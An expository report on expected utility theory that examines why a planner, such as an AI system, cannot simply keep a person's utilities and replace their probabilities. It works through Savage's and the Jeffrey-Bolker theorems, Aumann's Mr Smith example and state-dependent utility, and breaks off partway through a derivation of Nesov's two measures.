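# Preferences, beliefs, and what goes wrong when an AI replaces a person's probabilities but keeps their utilities

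## Probabilities, utilities and the replacement of a person's beliefs

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It describes a person with a probability function, which measures how likely they think each possible state of the world is, and a utility function, which measures how much they value each possible outcome. Economists use the theory to predict what people do, philosophers use it to argue about what people ought to do, and AI researchers use it to build systems that infer what people want.

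Describing people by their probabilities and utilities suggests a way to help them. A "planner" is anyone who chooses on another person's behalf, whether an official, an adviser or an AI system. A planner who thinks the person has sensible wants but mistaken expectations can keep the person's utilities, replace their probabilities with better ones and act on the result. Sometimes the person then gets exactly what they wanted. That success depends on several assumptions, which are easy to overlook because the standard example satisfies them all.

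### States, acts and outcomes

A state is one way the world might be, which the person does not control and which affects the result of an act. An act is an option that gives one outcome in each state. An outcome is what the person ends up with, given the act they chose and the actual state of the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about a walker and an umbrella. It may rain or stay dry, so there are two states. She can take the umbrella or leave it, so there are two acts. She hates getting wet and finds the umbrella a nuisance, and she thinks rain slightly more likely than not. In numbers:

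| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: utility 5 | dry but encumbered: utility 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: utility 0 | dry and free: utility 10 |

Write P(s) for the probability she gives to state s, A(s) for the outcome of act A in that state, and U for her utility function. The expected utility of the act is then

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A(s)),

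where the sum runs over all the states and the probabilities add up to one. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it, and she should go on taking it as long as she thinks rain more likely than not, since at a probability of one half the two acts tie.

The gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the utilities become 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, their order stays the same. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it. The unit and the zero point are still arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

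People reveal the size of these gaps by the risks they take. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), a paper on utilitarian ethics, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of a Mr X who pays $5 for a ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, so the ticket loses money on average. If Mr X is choosing sensibly, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5 does. Perhaps he badly needs a car and the prize would cover the deposit.

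### Two readings of one formula

On one view, a person's probability and utility functions both come from her preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage defined probability through bets. The walker might be offered two bets with the same prize, one that pays if it rains and one that pays if her train is late. If she prefers the bet on rain, then for Savage that preference is what it means for her to consider rain more likely. He proved that preferences that obey his axioms fit exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique except for its unit and zero point. The result depends on strong assumptions about which acts a person can rank.

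A probability function and a utility function together represent a person's preferences if the resulting expected utilities rank acts as the person does. On what this report will call the preference-based reading, preferences come first, and the probabilities and utilities only summarise them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses nearly the same label and points out one attraction of the view, which is that people may be able to keep their choices consistent without ever computing an expected utility. As Harsanyi explained in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, economists have mostly taken this attitude to utility. Since Pareto, and especially since Hicks in 1939, they have treated a utility function as a convenient way of writing preferences down, and they could drop the word "utility" without losing anything but that convenience.

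On the belief-based reading, by contrast, beliefs are real states of mind that should be based on evidence, and together with desires they explain preferences. The walker prefers to take the umbrella because she expects rain, which she does because she saw this morning's forecast. If the forecast has since changed, her belief is out of date, no matter how she would bet.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey started this line of work in 1926 with his essay "Truth and Probability", which gave a psychological reading of probability. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this with a reading of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

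The preference-based and belief-based readings use the same formula, so they always give the same results, such as 5 for the umbrella. They differ on what kind of mistake a person makes by failing to maximise expected utility. On the preference-based reading, her preferences do not fit together, while on the belief-based reading, she has acted badly as judged by her own opinions. The survey chapter *Decision Theory* also notes that the requirement to maximise takes different forms under different interpretations.

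The step from the mathematics to a person's actual mental states is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Reality Condition: if one can represent a person as having certain probabilities and utilities, then the person really has them. Several philosophers reject it because if one can represent a person as maximising expected utility, one can also represent the same person as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. One reply is to stipulate that having a degree of belief just is having the matching preferences, which is the preference-based reading in its purest form. Another, from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, is that there are facts about belief, independent of preference, that rule out some representations. This is the belief-based reading, and anyone who adopts it has to specify what those facts are.

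A planner who wants to correct the walker already leans towards the belief-based reading of P. It is fairly clear what it means for a belief about rain to be mistaken, but much less clear what P could be mistaken about if it only summarises how someone ranks acts. A ranking can be inconsistent, but the walker's is perfectly consistent.

### Belief substitution

Belief substitution is the operation that such a planner carries out. Start with a representation of the person, the pair (P, U). The planner has a probability function of its own, Q, over the same states. It discards P, keeps U, and works out for every available act the sum

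Σ Q(s) × U(A(s)).

Then it chooses the act with the highest score.

Suppose the planner has seen the new forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.2. Taking the umbrella still scores 5, since the walker ends up dry and encumbered either way. Leaving it now scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the planner leaves the umbrella at home. This lowers her expected utility by 1 under her own probability of rain and raises it by 3 under the planner's. Both assign the same utilities to the outcomes and disagree only about the chance of rain.

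Belief substitution doesn't change the walker's mind. She may still believe there is a 0.6 chance of rain when she leaves without her umbrella. Advice differs because the planner gives her the forecast and she decides again for herself. If she fully accepted the forecast, advice and substitution would lead to the same act. If she doesn't accept it, she leaves the umbrella behind only under substitution.

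### The diamond in box B

The clearest success is an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on what a very powerful AI should aim at. Exactly one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, and the person he is asking knows this.

Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B. He gave several reasons for thinking that giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known it was in box B, he would have asked for that box instead.

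Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but the formula is easy to apply to his case. Suppose the diamond has utility 1 for Fred and an empty box has utility 0, and he thinks the diamond is in box A with probability 0.7. Under his own probabilities, the expected utility is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The planner's Q puts the diamond in B with certainty, so under Q the expected utility is 0 for A and 1 for B. Belief substitution therefore selects B, and Fred is delighted when he opens it.

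Fred's case is easier than the umbrella case for two reasons. The planner is certain, so the sizes of the utilities don't matter, and it only needs to know that Fred prefers a diamond to nothing. Fred can also open the box and see that the planner was right. The walker can't check the planner's estimate this way. If 0.2 is a good estimate, it still rains on about one such day in five, and she gets soaked and wishes she had her umbrella, although the planner chose as well as anyone could have. Fred's disappointment and regret are good evidence of a mistake only because the planner's information leaves no uncertainty about the outcome.

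The boxes were the start of a larger proposal, in which Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, so far as those wishes agree. Belief substitution models only the "knew more" part, which he explained with the same two boxes. In Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, so the AI's own beliefs would replace theirs. The formula simplifies even this part. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that humans aren't expected utility maximisers, so he was not assuming that an AI could find a distinct P and U in anyone's head and replace one of them. In the essay, the AI works from a model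 of the person's whole state of mind, by a process he left unspecified.

Yudkowsky also saw dangers in extrapolating what a person wants. He thought that people helping each other should not extrapolate past the point where a friend would readily agree, because human guesses about what others really want are unreliable and the urge to run other people's lives for their own good is strong. Under this rule, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to genies. He thought that if a genie warned Fred his wish was dangerous and then granted it on his indignant orders, this would be little better than shooting him.

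Yudkowsky's essay also includes a stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition on the question "muddled". Belief substitution cannot produce that verdict, because it uses the same U and Q as before and so still selects box B.

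### Harsanyi's true preferences

Economists had a version of this idea decades earlier. In his 1977 paper, Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones shown in the person's behaviour, including any based on factual errors, careless logic or strong passing emotions. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

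Harsanyi wanted the distinction because of a problem in his own ethics. He was a utilitarian who measured the good of society by how far people get what they prefer, and he held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. But people plainly want things that are bad for them. With true preferences, he could say so without an outside standard, because the person is mistaken by their own standards.

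In the later paper, where he wrote of "informed" preferences, Harsanyi gave a medical example with the same structure as the diamond example. Ron has pneumonia, and medicine A is the best treatment. He prefers medicine B because he believes it is the best, but it would do almost nothing for his type of pneumonia. His informed preference is for A. Recovery corresponds to the diamond and the medicines to the boxes, so belief substitution also favors A, by the same steps as before.

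Harsanyi's notion is broader than belief substitution because it also corrects bad reasoning and unsuitable moods, which replacing P with Q does not do. He also acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe in the way they observe actual preferences. This hardly matters for Ron, since everyone knows that a man with pneumonia wants to get well.

### What the success depends on

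The planner has to know both the person's probabilities and their utilities. Fred says he wants a diamond, but most planners must infer utilities from behaviour, which means assuming something about what the person believed. If Mr X thought his ticket had one chance in a hundred, buying it made sense as long as winning mattered to him at least about a hundred times as much as losing his stake. AI systems face the same difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of human choice that most such systems use, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, so although P drops out of the planner's final sum, the planner still needs it to estimate U. More than one pair of probabilities and utilities may fit the same choices, and in *Why the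 beliefs/values dichotomy?* Wei Dai asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky's AI should overrule the probabilities but respect the utilities.

The utilities must also concern outcomes alone. A diamond is worth the same to Fred whichever box it was in. Savage required this of every outcome, which means describing outcomes in enough detail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone going on an outing with friends can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. The outcome has to be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than "I have a bathing suit", because the suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts. Suppose the person expects to go to the beach and values the suit highly, but the planner knows that the friends are going to play tennis. If the planner keeps the high utility for the suit and changes only the probabilities, it will buy the suit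 instead of the racquet.

A person's expectations can also be part of what they value. Fred might enjoy the walk home because he thinks he has a diamond under his arm. In that case, a planner who sets aside his expectations also sets aside part of what he cares about.

A person's utilities can incorporate old beliefs. A commenter in the forum thread *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* illustrated this by changing the box example. Suppose people know nothing of any diamond and simply value blue boxes, because their ancestors could always exchange one for food at a jeweller's. A planner given that utility function and perfect knowledge of where the diamond is would still collect blue boxes, whether empty or full. Such a value is not always obviously an error. Harsanyi described an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to love it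 for its own sake, and few people would want a planner to undo that.

A correct probability has to exist, and the planner has to know it. In Fred's case, there is a fact about where the diamond is. Harsanyi's definition requires all the relevant information, but he admitted that nobody can really predict the future. The best anyone can do, he thought, is to list the likely scenarios and give each the most appropriate probability in light of the best information available. This standard is weaker than correctness, because two careful planners with the same information could meet it with different probabilities and choose different acts for the same person.

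Finally, the planner has to carry out the whole plan, because box B scores 1 only if Fred keeps it and opens it. Suppose the planner hands him box B and leaves, and Fred, still sure that the diamond is in A, swaps boxes with the next person he meets. He goes home with an empty box, just as he would have if the planner had given him the box he asked for.

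## How far choices fix a person's probabilities

A planner can look up the weather forecast, but it mostly has to infer from the walker's choices what she expects and how much she hates getting wet. By Savage's 1954 theorem, an observer who knows her choices could calculate a probability function that fits them. That function is unique only under a convention about utility, and her choices can't show whether the convention is true of her.

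### What Savage proved

Savage's theorem starts from a person's ranking of acts, where an act is any way of assigning outcomes to states. The person has to be able to rank all such acts. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it fixes the person's probabilities exactly, and fixes their utilities except for the choice of unit and zero point. So if the theorem gives the walker a probability of 0.6 for rain, a probability of 0.59 doesn't fit the walker's ranking.

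Three of the axioms matter here. The first is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect which act the person prefers. Suppose the walker is comparing two bets that both pay her $10 if it snows. If both paid $50 for snow instead, she should still prefer the same bet. This principle allows expected utility to be a sum with a separate term for each state.

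The other two concern state independence and apply to events, which are sets of states. Under Savage's third postulate, which I will call the ranking axiom, a person ranks outcomes the same way in every event that matters to her choices. If the walker prefers $10 to $5, she also prefers $10 to $5 if it rains.

Under Savage's fourth postulate, the stakes axiom, the size of a prize should not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on a late train when the prize is $100, she should have the same preference when the prize is $9. Savage could therefore define the event she considers more likely as the one she would rather bet on. His remaining axioms turn this order of likelihood into numbers. They require infinitely many states, although later versions of the theorem need only finitely many because they assume a richer set of outcomes.

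### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known difficulty comes from a letter by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) adds that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering her husband bets on success and failure.

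Baccelli works through four versions of the case. In all of them Mr Smith maximises expected utility and has a definite probability for success. If his wife lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. The versions differ in what money would be worth to him if she died.

In the first, her death would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would have utility √x instead of x. He gives the operation an even chance. He can bet on failure, with probability 0.5, or take a long shot that pays only if the operation succeeds and he also wins a one-in-five draw, with probability 0.1. When the prize is $100, the long shot has expected utility 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on failure has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he takes the long shot. When the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on failure. This switch violates the stakes axiom, and the decision theorist can't tell from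 his bets which event he thinks more likely. But becoming more cautious after a bereavement isn't irrational. As Baccelli points out, this way of measuring beliefs requires the axiom, but a reasonable person can violate it.

In the second version, Mr Smith would turn to prayer and find money a burden if his wife died, so x dollars would then have utility −x. He puts the chance of success at two thirds. A dollar that he gets either way is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so he wants it, but he would rather not have it if she dies, which violates the ranking axiom. He would even rather bet on something impossible, which is worth 0, than bet on failure for a dollar prize, which is worth −1/3. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he considers failure less likely than an impossible event.

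The decision theorist can see that something is wrong in these two versions. In the third, Mr Smith would be so devastated by a failed operation that no amount of money would matter to him. He again gives the operation an even chance of success, but he has no reason to pay anything for a bet on failure. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the theorem assigns failure a probability of zero. Baccelli compares him to a local expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election but dreads this so much that he wouldn't care about any winnings. A stranger who followed the expert's bets would back the wrong candidate.

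In the last version, Mr Smith would carry on if his wife died but enjoy everything half as much, so a dollar would then be worth half a unit to him. He gives the operation an even chance, so a dollar paid if it succeeds has an expected utility of 0.5, and a dollar paid if it fails has an expected utility of 0.25. A man who valued money equally either way and put the chance of success at two thirds would make exactly the same bets. Savage's theorem also gives two thirds. If Mrs Smith goes ahead because she thinks her husband puts her chances at two thirds, she is relying on a number that mixes his medical opinion with his expected grief.

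### Karni's transformation

The same thing can happen with any person and any set of states. The economist Edi Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general recipe. Take a pair (P, U) that represents someone's preferences, and choose any function g that gives each state a positive number. Multiply each probability by g(s) and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

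P′(s) = P(s) × g(s) / G, where G = Σ P(s) × g(s).

Then divide the utility of every outcome in state s by the same g(s):

U′(x, s) = U(x) / g(s).

The new expected utility of an act A is

Σ P′(s) × U′(A(s), s) = Σ [P(s) × g(s) / G] × [U(A(s)) / g(s)] = EU(A) / G.

In each state g(s) cancels, which leaves the old expected utility divided by G. Since G is the same positive number for every act, the ranking of acts stays exactly as it was. (With infinitely many states, g also has to be bounded, and the sums become integrals.)

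For the walker, let g be 1 if it rains and 1/2 if it doesn't. Her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.6 and 0.2, with a total of 0.8, and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. Her utilities stay the same in the rain and double when it is dry:

| | Rain (probability 0.75) | No rain (probability 0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 20 | 5 |

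The expected utilities were 5 and 4, and both are now a quarter higher. On this description, she is more confident of rain, and what happens to her on a dry day matters twice as much. That could easily be true of someone who likes fine weather. Nobody can test it by offering her more bets, because the transformation multiplies the expected utility of every bet by the same factor.

This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem. He proved that P is unique among representations in which utility depends only on the outcome. The axioms guarantee that one such representation exists, but not that it describes the person correctly. Savage's uniqueness result treats constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, as having the same utility in every state too. Karni calls this a convention and argues that it has no meaning in terms of choice, so no observed choice could refute it.

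The ranking and stakes axioms exclude only some kinds of state-dependent utility, which is utility that varies with the state as well as with the outcome. They exclude the cautious and the ascetic Mr Smith, for example. But if all the utilities in one state double, the person still ranks outcomes in the same order there and is still willing to take the same risks, so neither axiom fails.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows that a person's choices put few limits on their probabilities. Suppose that P gives every state a positive probability, and let Q be any other probability function that does the same. Setting g(s) = Q(s)/P(s) turns P into Q, so Q fits the person's choices as well as P does. With a finite number of states, one could even describe everyone who obeys Savage's axioms as thinking all the states equally likely, and attribute all the differences between them to utility.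 Choices also don't show which states a person thinks impossible, as the devastated Mr Smith illustrates. If someone's choices depend on what they would get in a state, the person must give that state a positive probability, but their choices don't show how high it is.

Choices reveal much more about utility than about probability. Within any state that affects the person's choices, the transformation preserves the order of the outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps between them and the person's aversion to risk. An observer can therefore learn that the walker would much rather be dry than wet in the rain. But the observer can't learn how a gap in one state compares with a gap in another, because her choices reflect only the product of probability and utility. A planner that substitutes new probabilities needs that comparison because it adds up utilities from different states.

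### Two currencies

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which a rule that might seem natural gives two incompatible answers. The rule is to treat money as having constant utility unless there is a special reason, such as grief, to think otherwise. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) has a version with two states that differ only in the exchange rate between two currencies, here called crowns and florins. A crown is worth one florin in the first state and half a florin in the second.

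Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a crown in the first of two states and winning a crown in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the sums are small enough that, within a state, each extra crown adds the same utility. An observer who assumes that a crown has the same utility in both states concludes that she gives each state probability 1/2.

Another observer keeps accounts in florins. The crown is worth one florin in the first state and half a florin in the second, so this observer sees that she is indifferent between one florin in the first state and half a florin in the second. If florins have constant utility, then

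P(first) × 1 = P(second) × 1/2,

which gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Both observers have applied Savage's method correctly to the same preferences, and each has found a "unique" probability function. The second can be reached from the first by Karni's transformation, with g equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second.

The original example has three states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. The person is indifferent between winning a dollar in any of them. Treating dollars as constant in value across the states gives each state a probability of one third. Treating yen as constant instead gives probabilities proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, or about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

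One could try to choose between the currencies by asking where she lives and what she buys. This might show that dollars matter more to her than yen, but it uses information that her bets don't contain. It might also show that neither currency has constant utility for her, if the prices of the things she buys change with the exchange rate.

Ramsey's method runs into the same difficulty. He started from an event he called ethically neutral, one the person doesn't care about in itself. Suppose one bet gives her a good prize if the event happens and a worse one if it doesn't, and a second bet swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the two bets, Ramsey gave the event probability 1/2. Some of his followers define neutrality by this indifference. But the person in the currency example has the same indifference when the prizes are in crowns, and her choices also fit a probability of 1/3.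 To rule out 1/3, one has to assume that each prize is worth the same to her in both states. Baccelli concludes that Ramsey's approach doesn't differ significantly from Savage's in this respect.

### Savage's reply to Aumann

An obvious way to handle Mr Smith's case is to describe the outcomes more fully. "$100 and my wife is alive" is a different outcome from "$100 and my wife is dead", and he naturally values them differently. Once the outcome includes whether his wife is alive, the utility of money no longer has to depend on the state to account for his grief. The previous section used the same remedy for the bathing suit and the tennis racquet.

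But Savage's proof also needs a constant act for every outcome. As *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) points out, this is a highly problematic assumption that doesn't appear among his postulates. Under the fuller description, there would have to be an act that leaves Mr Smith with $100 and a living wife even in the state where the operation kills her. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory does without such acts, but it ties probabilities to preferences more loosely.)

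Savage replied to Aumann later in January 1971. He agreed that the difficulties were serious but said he would live with them until something better came along. He saw his theory as a framework for a large class of decision problems, and he thought it acceptable to depart somewhat from common sense to fit problems into it. For example, he was willing to contemplate Mrs Smith dying in the medical sense and then returning to her husband in good health.

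This reply preserves the constant acts, but nobody can offer Mr Smith an act that brings his wife back. The decision theorist would have to ask him how he would rank it and could never observe him choosing it. A method that was supposed to reveal beliefs through behaviour would then depend on answers to strange hypothetical questions. The reply also doesn't rule out Karni's transformation. Even if Mr Smith can rank these acts, the theorist still has to assume that having his wife back in good health would be worth the same to him in both states.

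### How serious the problem is

On the preference-based reading, probabilities only summarise preferences, so treating constant acts as having constant utility is a choice of notation, like measuring temperature in Celsius, and one might see no problem to solve. The downhearted Mr Smith's probability of success is then two thirds by definition, but it is no longer an answer to his wife's question, which was about his opinion as a surgeon.

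Karni also gives a practical reason why this matters, citing work on insurance in which the client's conduct affects the risk. An insurer may represent the client's present preferences perfectly and still have the client's probabilities and utilities wrong. When new information arrives, the insurer may mispredict what the client will prefer and offer a policy that the client accepts but that creates the wrong incentives.

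Baccelli (2015) objects to defending the convention as a useful simplification. He argues that economists usually excuse a simplification because it approximates the facts, but choices can't show whether this one is even approximately true. He calls it "a metaphysical commitment of sorts". Economists also do without the convention when they aren't trying to measure beliefs. In insurance economics, for example, they commonly let the utility of money depend on a person's health.

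Baccelli argued, under certain assumptions, against two conclusions that he said the literature had settled on by 2019. The first is that the problem affects every theory that infers beliefs from choices, whether or not it uses expected utility. The second is that choices can identify a person's beliefs only if that person can influence which state comes about.

Influence helps because it gives different acts different probabilities. Suppose that the chance of one state is 0.6 after one act and 0.3 after another. To apply Karni's transformation, an observer has to multiply both sets of probabilities by the same g. The two totals also have to be equal, since dividing the scores of different acts by different numbers could change their ranking. Setting both totals to 1 gives

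0.6 × g(first) + 0.4 × g(second) = 1

0.3 × g(first) + 0.7 × g(second) = 1.

The only solution is g = 1 in both states, which changes nothing. With only one probability function, there would be one equation with two unknowns, and so infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves more generally that beliefs are fully identifiable when the person's acts involve as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. Functions are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

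He then points out that acts can have different probabilities even when the person has no influence over events. In maxmin expected utility theory, a person has a range of probabilities and judges each act by the one that makes it look worst. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. She uses 0.6 when she considers leaving her umbrella at home and 0.3 when she considers a bet that pays if it rains. She can't affect the weather, but her choices involve two probability functions, so the same two equations apply.

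Baccelli doesn't think this rescues the project of reading beliefs off choices. The result assumes that any dependence of utility on the state is the same for every act, which is weaker than Savage's convention but the same sort of assumption. It is also doubtful that the range of probabilities in maxmin expected utility measures belief alone, because someone who dislikes uncertainty may choose as if her range were wider than it is. And choices alone still can't determine the probabilities of a person who maximises expected utility with a single probability function. Baccelli concludes that the problem is more complicated than people had thought, and no less serious. Belief substitution describes people as maximising expected utility with a single probability function, so a planner who relies on it needs evidence of their beliefs other than their choices.

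## How probability and utility mix in Jeffrey's theory

Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function, but only for someone who can rank acts that nobody could perform. Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ethan Bolker then stated the theorems that connect the theory to preferences in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). In their theory, a person's preferences usually fit a range of probability functions, each with its own utilities.

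### One set of propositions

Jeffrey replaced Savage's states, outcomes and acts with propositions, such as "it rains", "I take the umbrella" or "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Every proposition has a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how welcome the news that it is true would be.

Most propositions could be true in several ways. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true. If A₁ and A₂ can't both be true, then

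U(A₁ or A₂) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)].

Desirabilities change when probabilities do, as Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. An example from Broome (1990), *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, is a swim with a risk of cramp. Suppose a swimmer gives probability 0.45 to swimming without cramp, which has desirability 6 for her, and 0.05 to swimming and getting cramp, which has desirability −10. The swim then has desirability (2.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4.4. If she thought she was as likely as not to get cramp when she swims, its desirability would be −2.

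Savage had used a swim as an example of an outcome, something with a utility of its own. Broome objects that how much people want a swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp. How bad they think cramp would be depends on how likely they think they are to drown, and so on. Bolker's axioms assume that any proposition can be split into more specific ones, so this dependence never ends. Jeffrey's theory therefore has no outcomes whose desirability is independent of the person's beliefs.

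This is awkward for belief substitution, which needs to keep a person's utilities while changing the probabilities. Broome discusses the "ex post" approach, a version of the same idea for whole societies, which respects what people want from outcomes but not their opinions about what is likely. The approach isn't possible in the Bolker-Jeffrey theory. Broome considers this a strong objection to it but not necessarily a conclusive one, since complete possible worlds, which leave nothing unspecified, might serve as outcomes.

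Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that people can keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent comparison of his theory with Savage's, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack otherwise. Savage's theory might require people to rank such an act, but Jeffrey's doesn't. Jeffrey's theory also lets people have beliefs about their own acts, which have no probabilities in Savage's theory.

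### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

The two most important axioms are averaging and impartiality. The averaging axiom says that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" lies between them in the person's ranking. The impartiality axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose the person would welcome A and B equally, and C is better news than either. If B is more likely than A, it dilutes the good news more, so the person prefers "A or C" to "B or C". For example, let A and B have desirability 0 and probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and let C have desirability 1 and probability 0.2. Then "A or C" has desirability 0.5, and "B or C" has desirability 1/3. The impartiality axiom requires this test of which is more likely to give the same result whatever C is, much as Savage's stakes axiom requires the result not to depend on the size of the prize.

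The test works only when A and B are equally welcome. It can't show whether someone thinks good news is more likely than bad news, and the probabilities are not unique for such comparisons.

To state the theorem, write Q(A) for P(A) × U(A), so that desirability is the ratio Q(A)/P(A). Two pairs (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) give the same ranking of propositions if and only if

Q′ = aQ + bP and P′ = cQ + dP,

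where ad − bc is positive and P′ is a probability function that gives every proposition in the ranking a positive probability. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new desirability:

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

If c is zero, only the unit and zero point of desirability change, as in Savage's theory. Otherwise, the probabilities change too.

Jeffrey suggested giving desirability zero to anything that is certain to be true, so that good news has positive desirability and bad news negative. With that choice, d equals 1 and the new probabilities are

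P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × U(A)).

A positive c raises the probability of good news and lowers the probability of bad news, while a negative c does the opposite. News that is neither good nor bad keeps its probability. If desirabilities range from −1 to 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1. A proposition with desirability 0.5 and probability 0.2 could then have any probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

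This leaves less freedom than Karni's transformation, because one number, c, determines all the probabilities, while Karni's can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number. But Bolker also starts with more information, because he assumes the person can rank every proposition, including many that nobody could choose to make true.

The probabilities are unique when desirability is unbounded both above and below. The factor 1 + c × U(A) must be positive for every A, and in this case any nonzero c makes it negative for some A, so c must be zero. If desirability is unbounded in only one direction, the probabilities aren't unique, because a suitable nonzero c turns desirability into a bounded function with the same ranking.

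Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities because one could use them to construct a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory allows them because, in his theory, one can't construct gambles by assigning arbitrary probabilities to outcomes. But it is hard to tell whether a given person's desirabilities are unbounded. Broome notes that Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unboundedness. Broome finds the condition opaque, and he doesn't think anyone has explained what is special about preferences that give rise to unbounded desirabilities.

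### Eve's paper

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, put outcomes back into a theory of this kind. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and is waiting to hear whether the editors will reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. They also give numbers for a case with three outcomes, which fit Eve well:

| | Probability (first version) | Desirability (first version) | Probability (second version) | Desirability (second version) |
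|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Revision | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Acceptance | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

She would rank all possible news about her paper in the same order in both versions. For instance, she might hear that the editors have made a final decision, but not what it is. In the first version, this news has desirability 1/2, the same as a request for revision. In the second, both have desirability 3/4. News that the editors haven't accepted the paper is worse in both versions, with desirability 1/4 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

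The second Eve is more optimistic, but she sees less difference between a revision and an acceptance. Samet and Schmeidler prove that this trade-off is general. All the probability functions that fit a person's ranking can be ordered from least to most optimistic, and the more optimistic the function, the smaller the person's relative gain from moving up to the best outcomes.

Suppose a planner knows that the journal accepts a third of papers like Eve's. It would consider the first Eve well informed and the second overconfident, but it can't tell from her ranking which of them she is.

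### Nesov's two measures

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory and AI, found a form of expected utility that makes the symmetry easier to see. Take a finite number of possibilities x with probabilities p(x) and utilities u(x). Adding a constant makes all the utilities positive, and changing the unit makes the overall expected utility 1. Neither step affects the ranking. Now define

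q(x) = p(x) × u(x).

The numbers q(x) are positive and add up to one, so q is a probability function as well. Write P(A) and Q(A) for the sums of p(x) and q(x) over the possibilities in which A is true. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ p(x) × u(x) / Σ p(x) = Q(A)/P(A),

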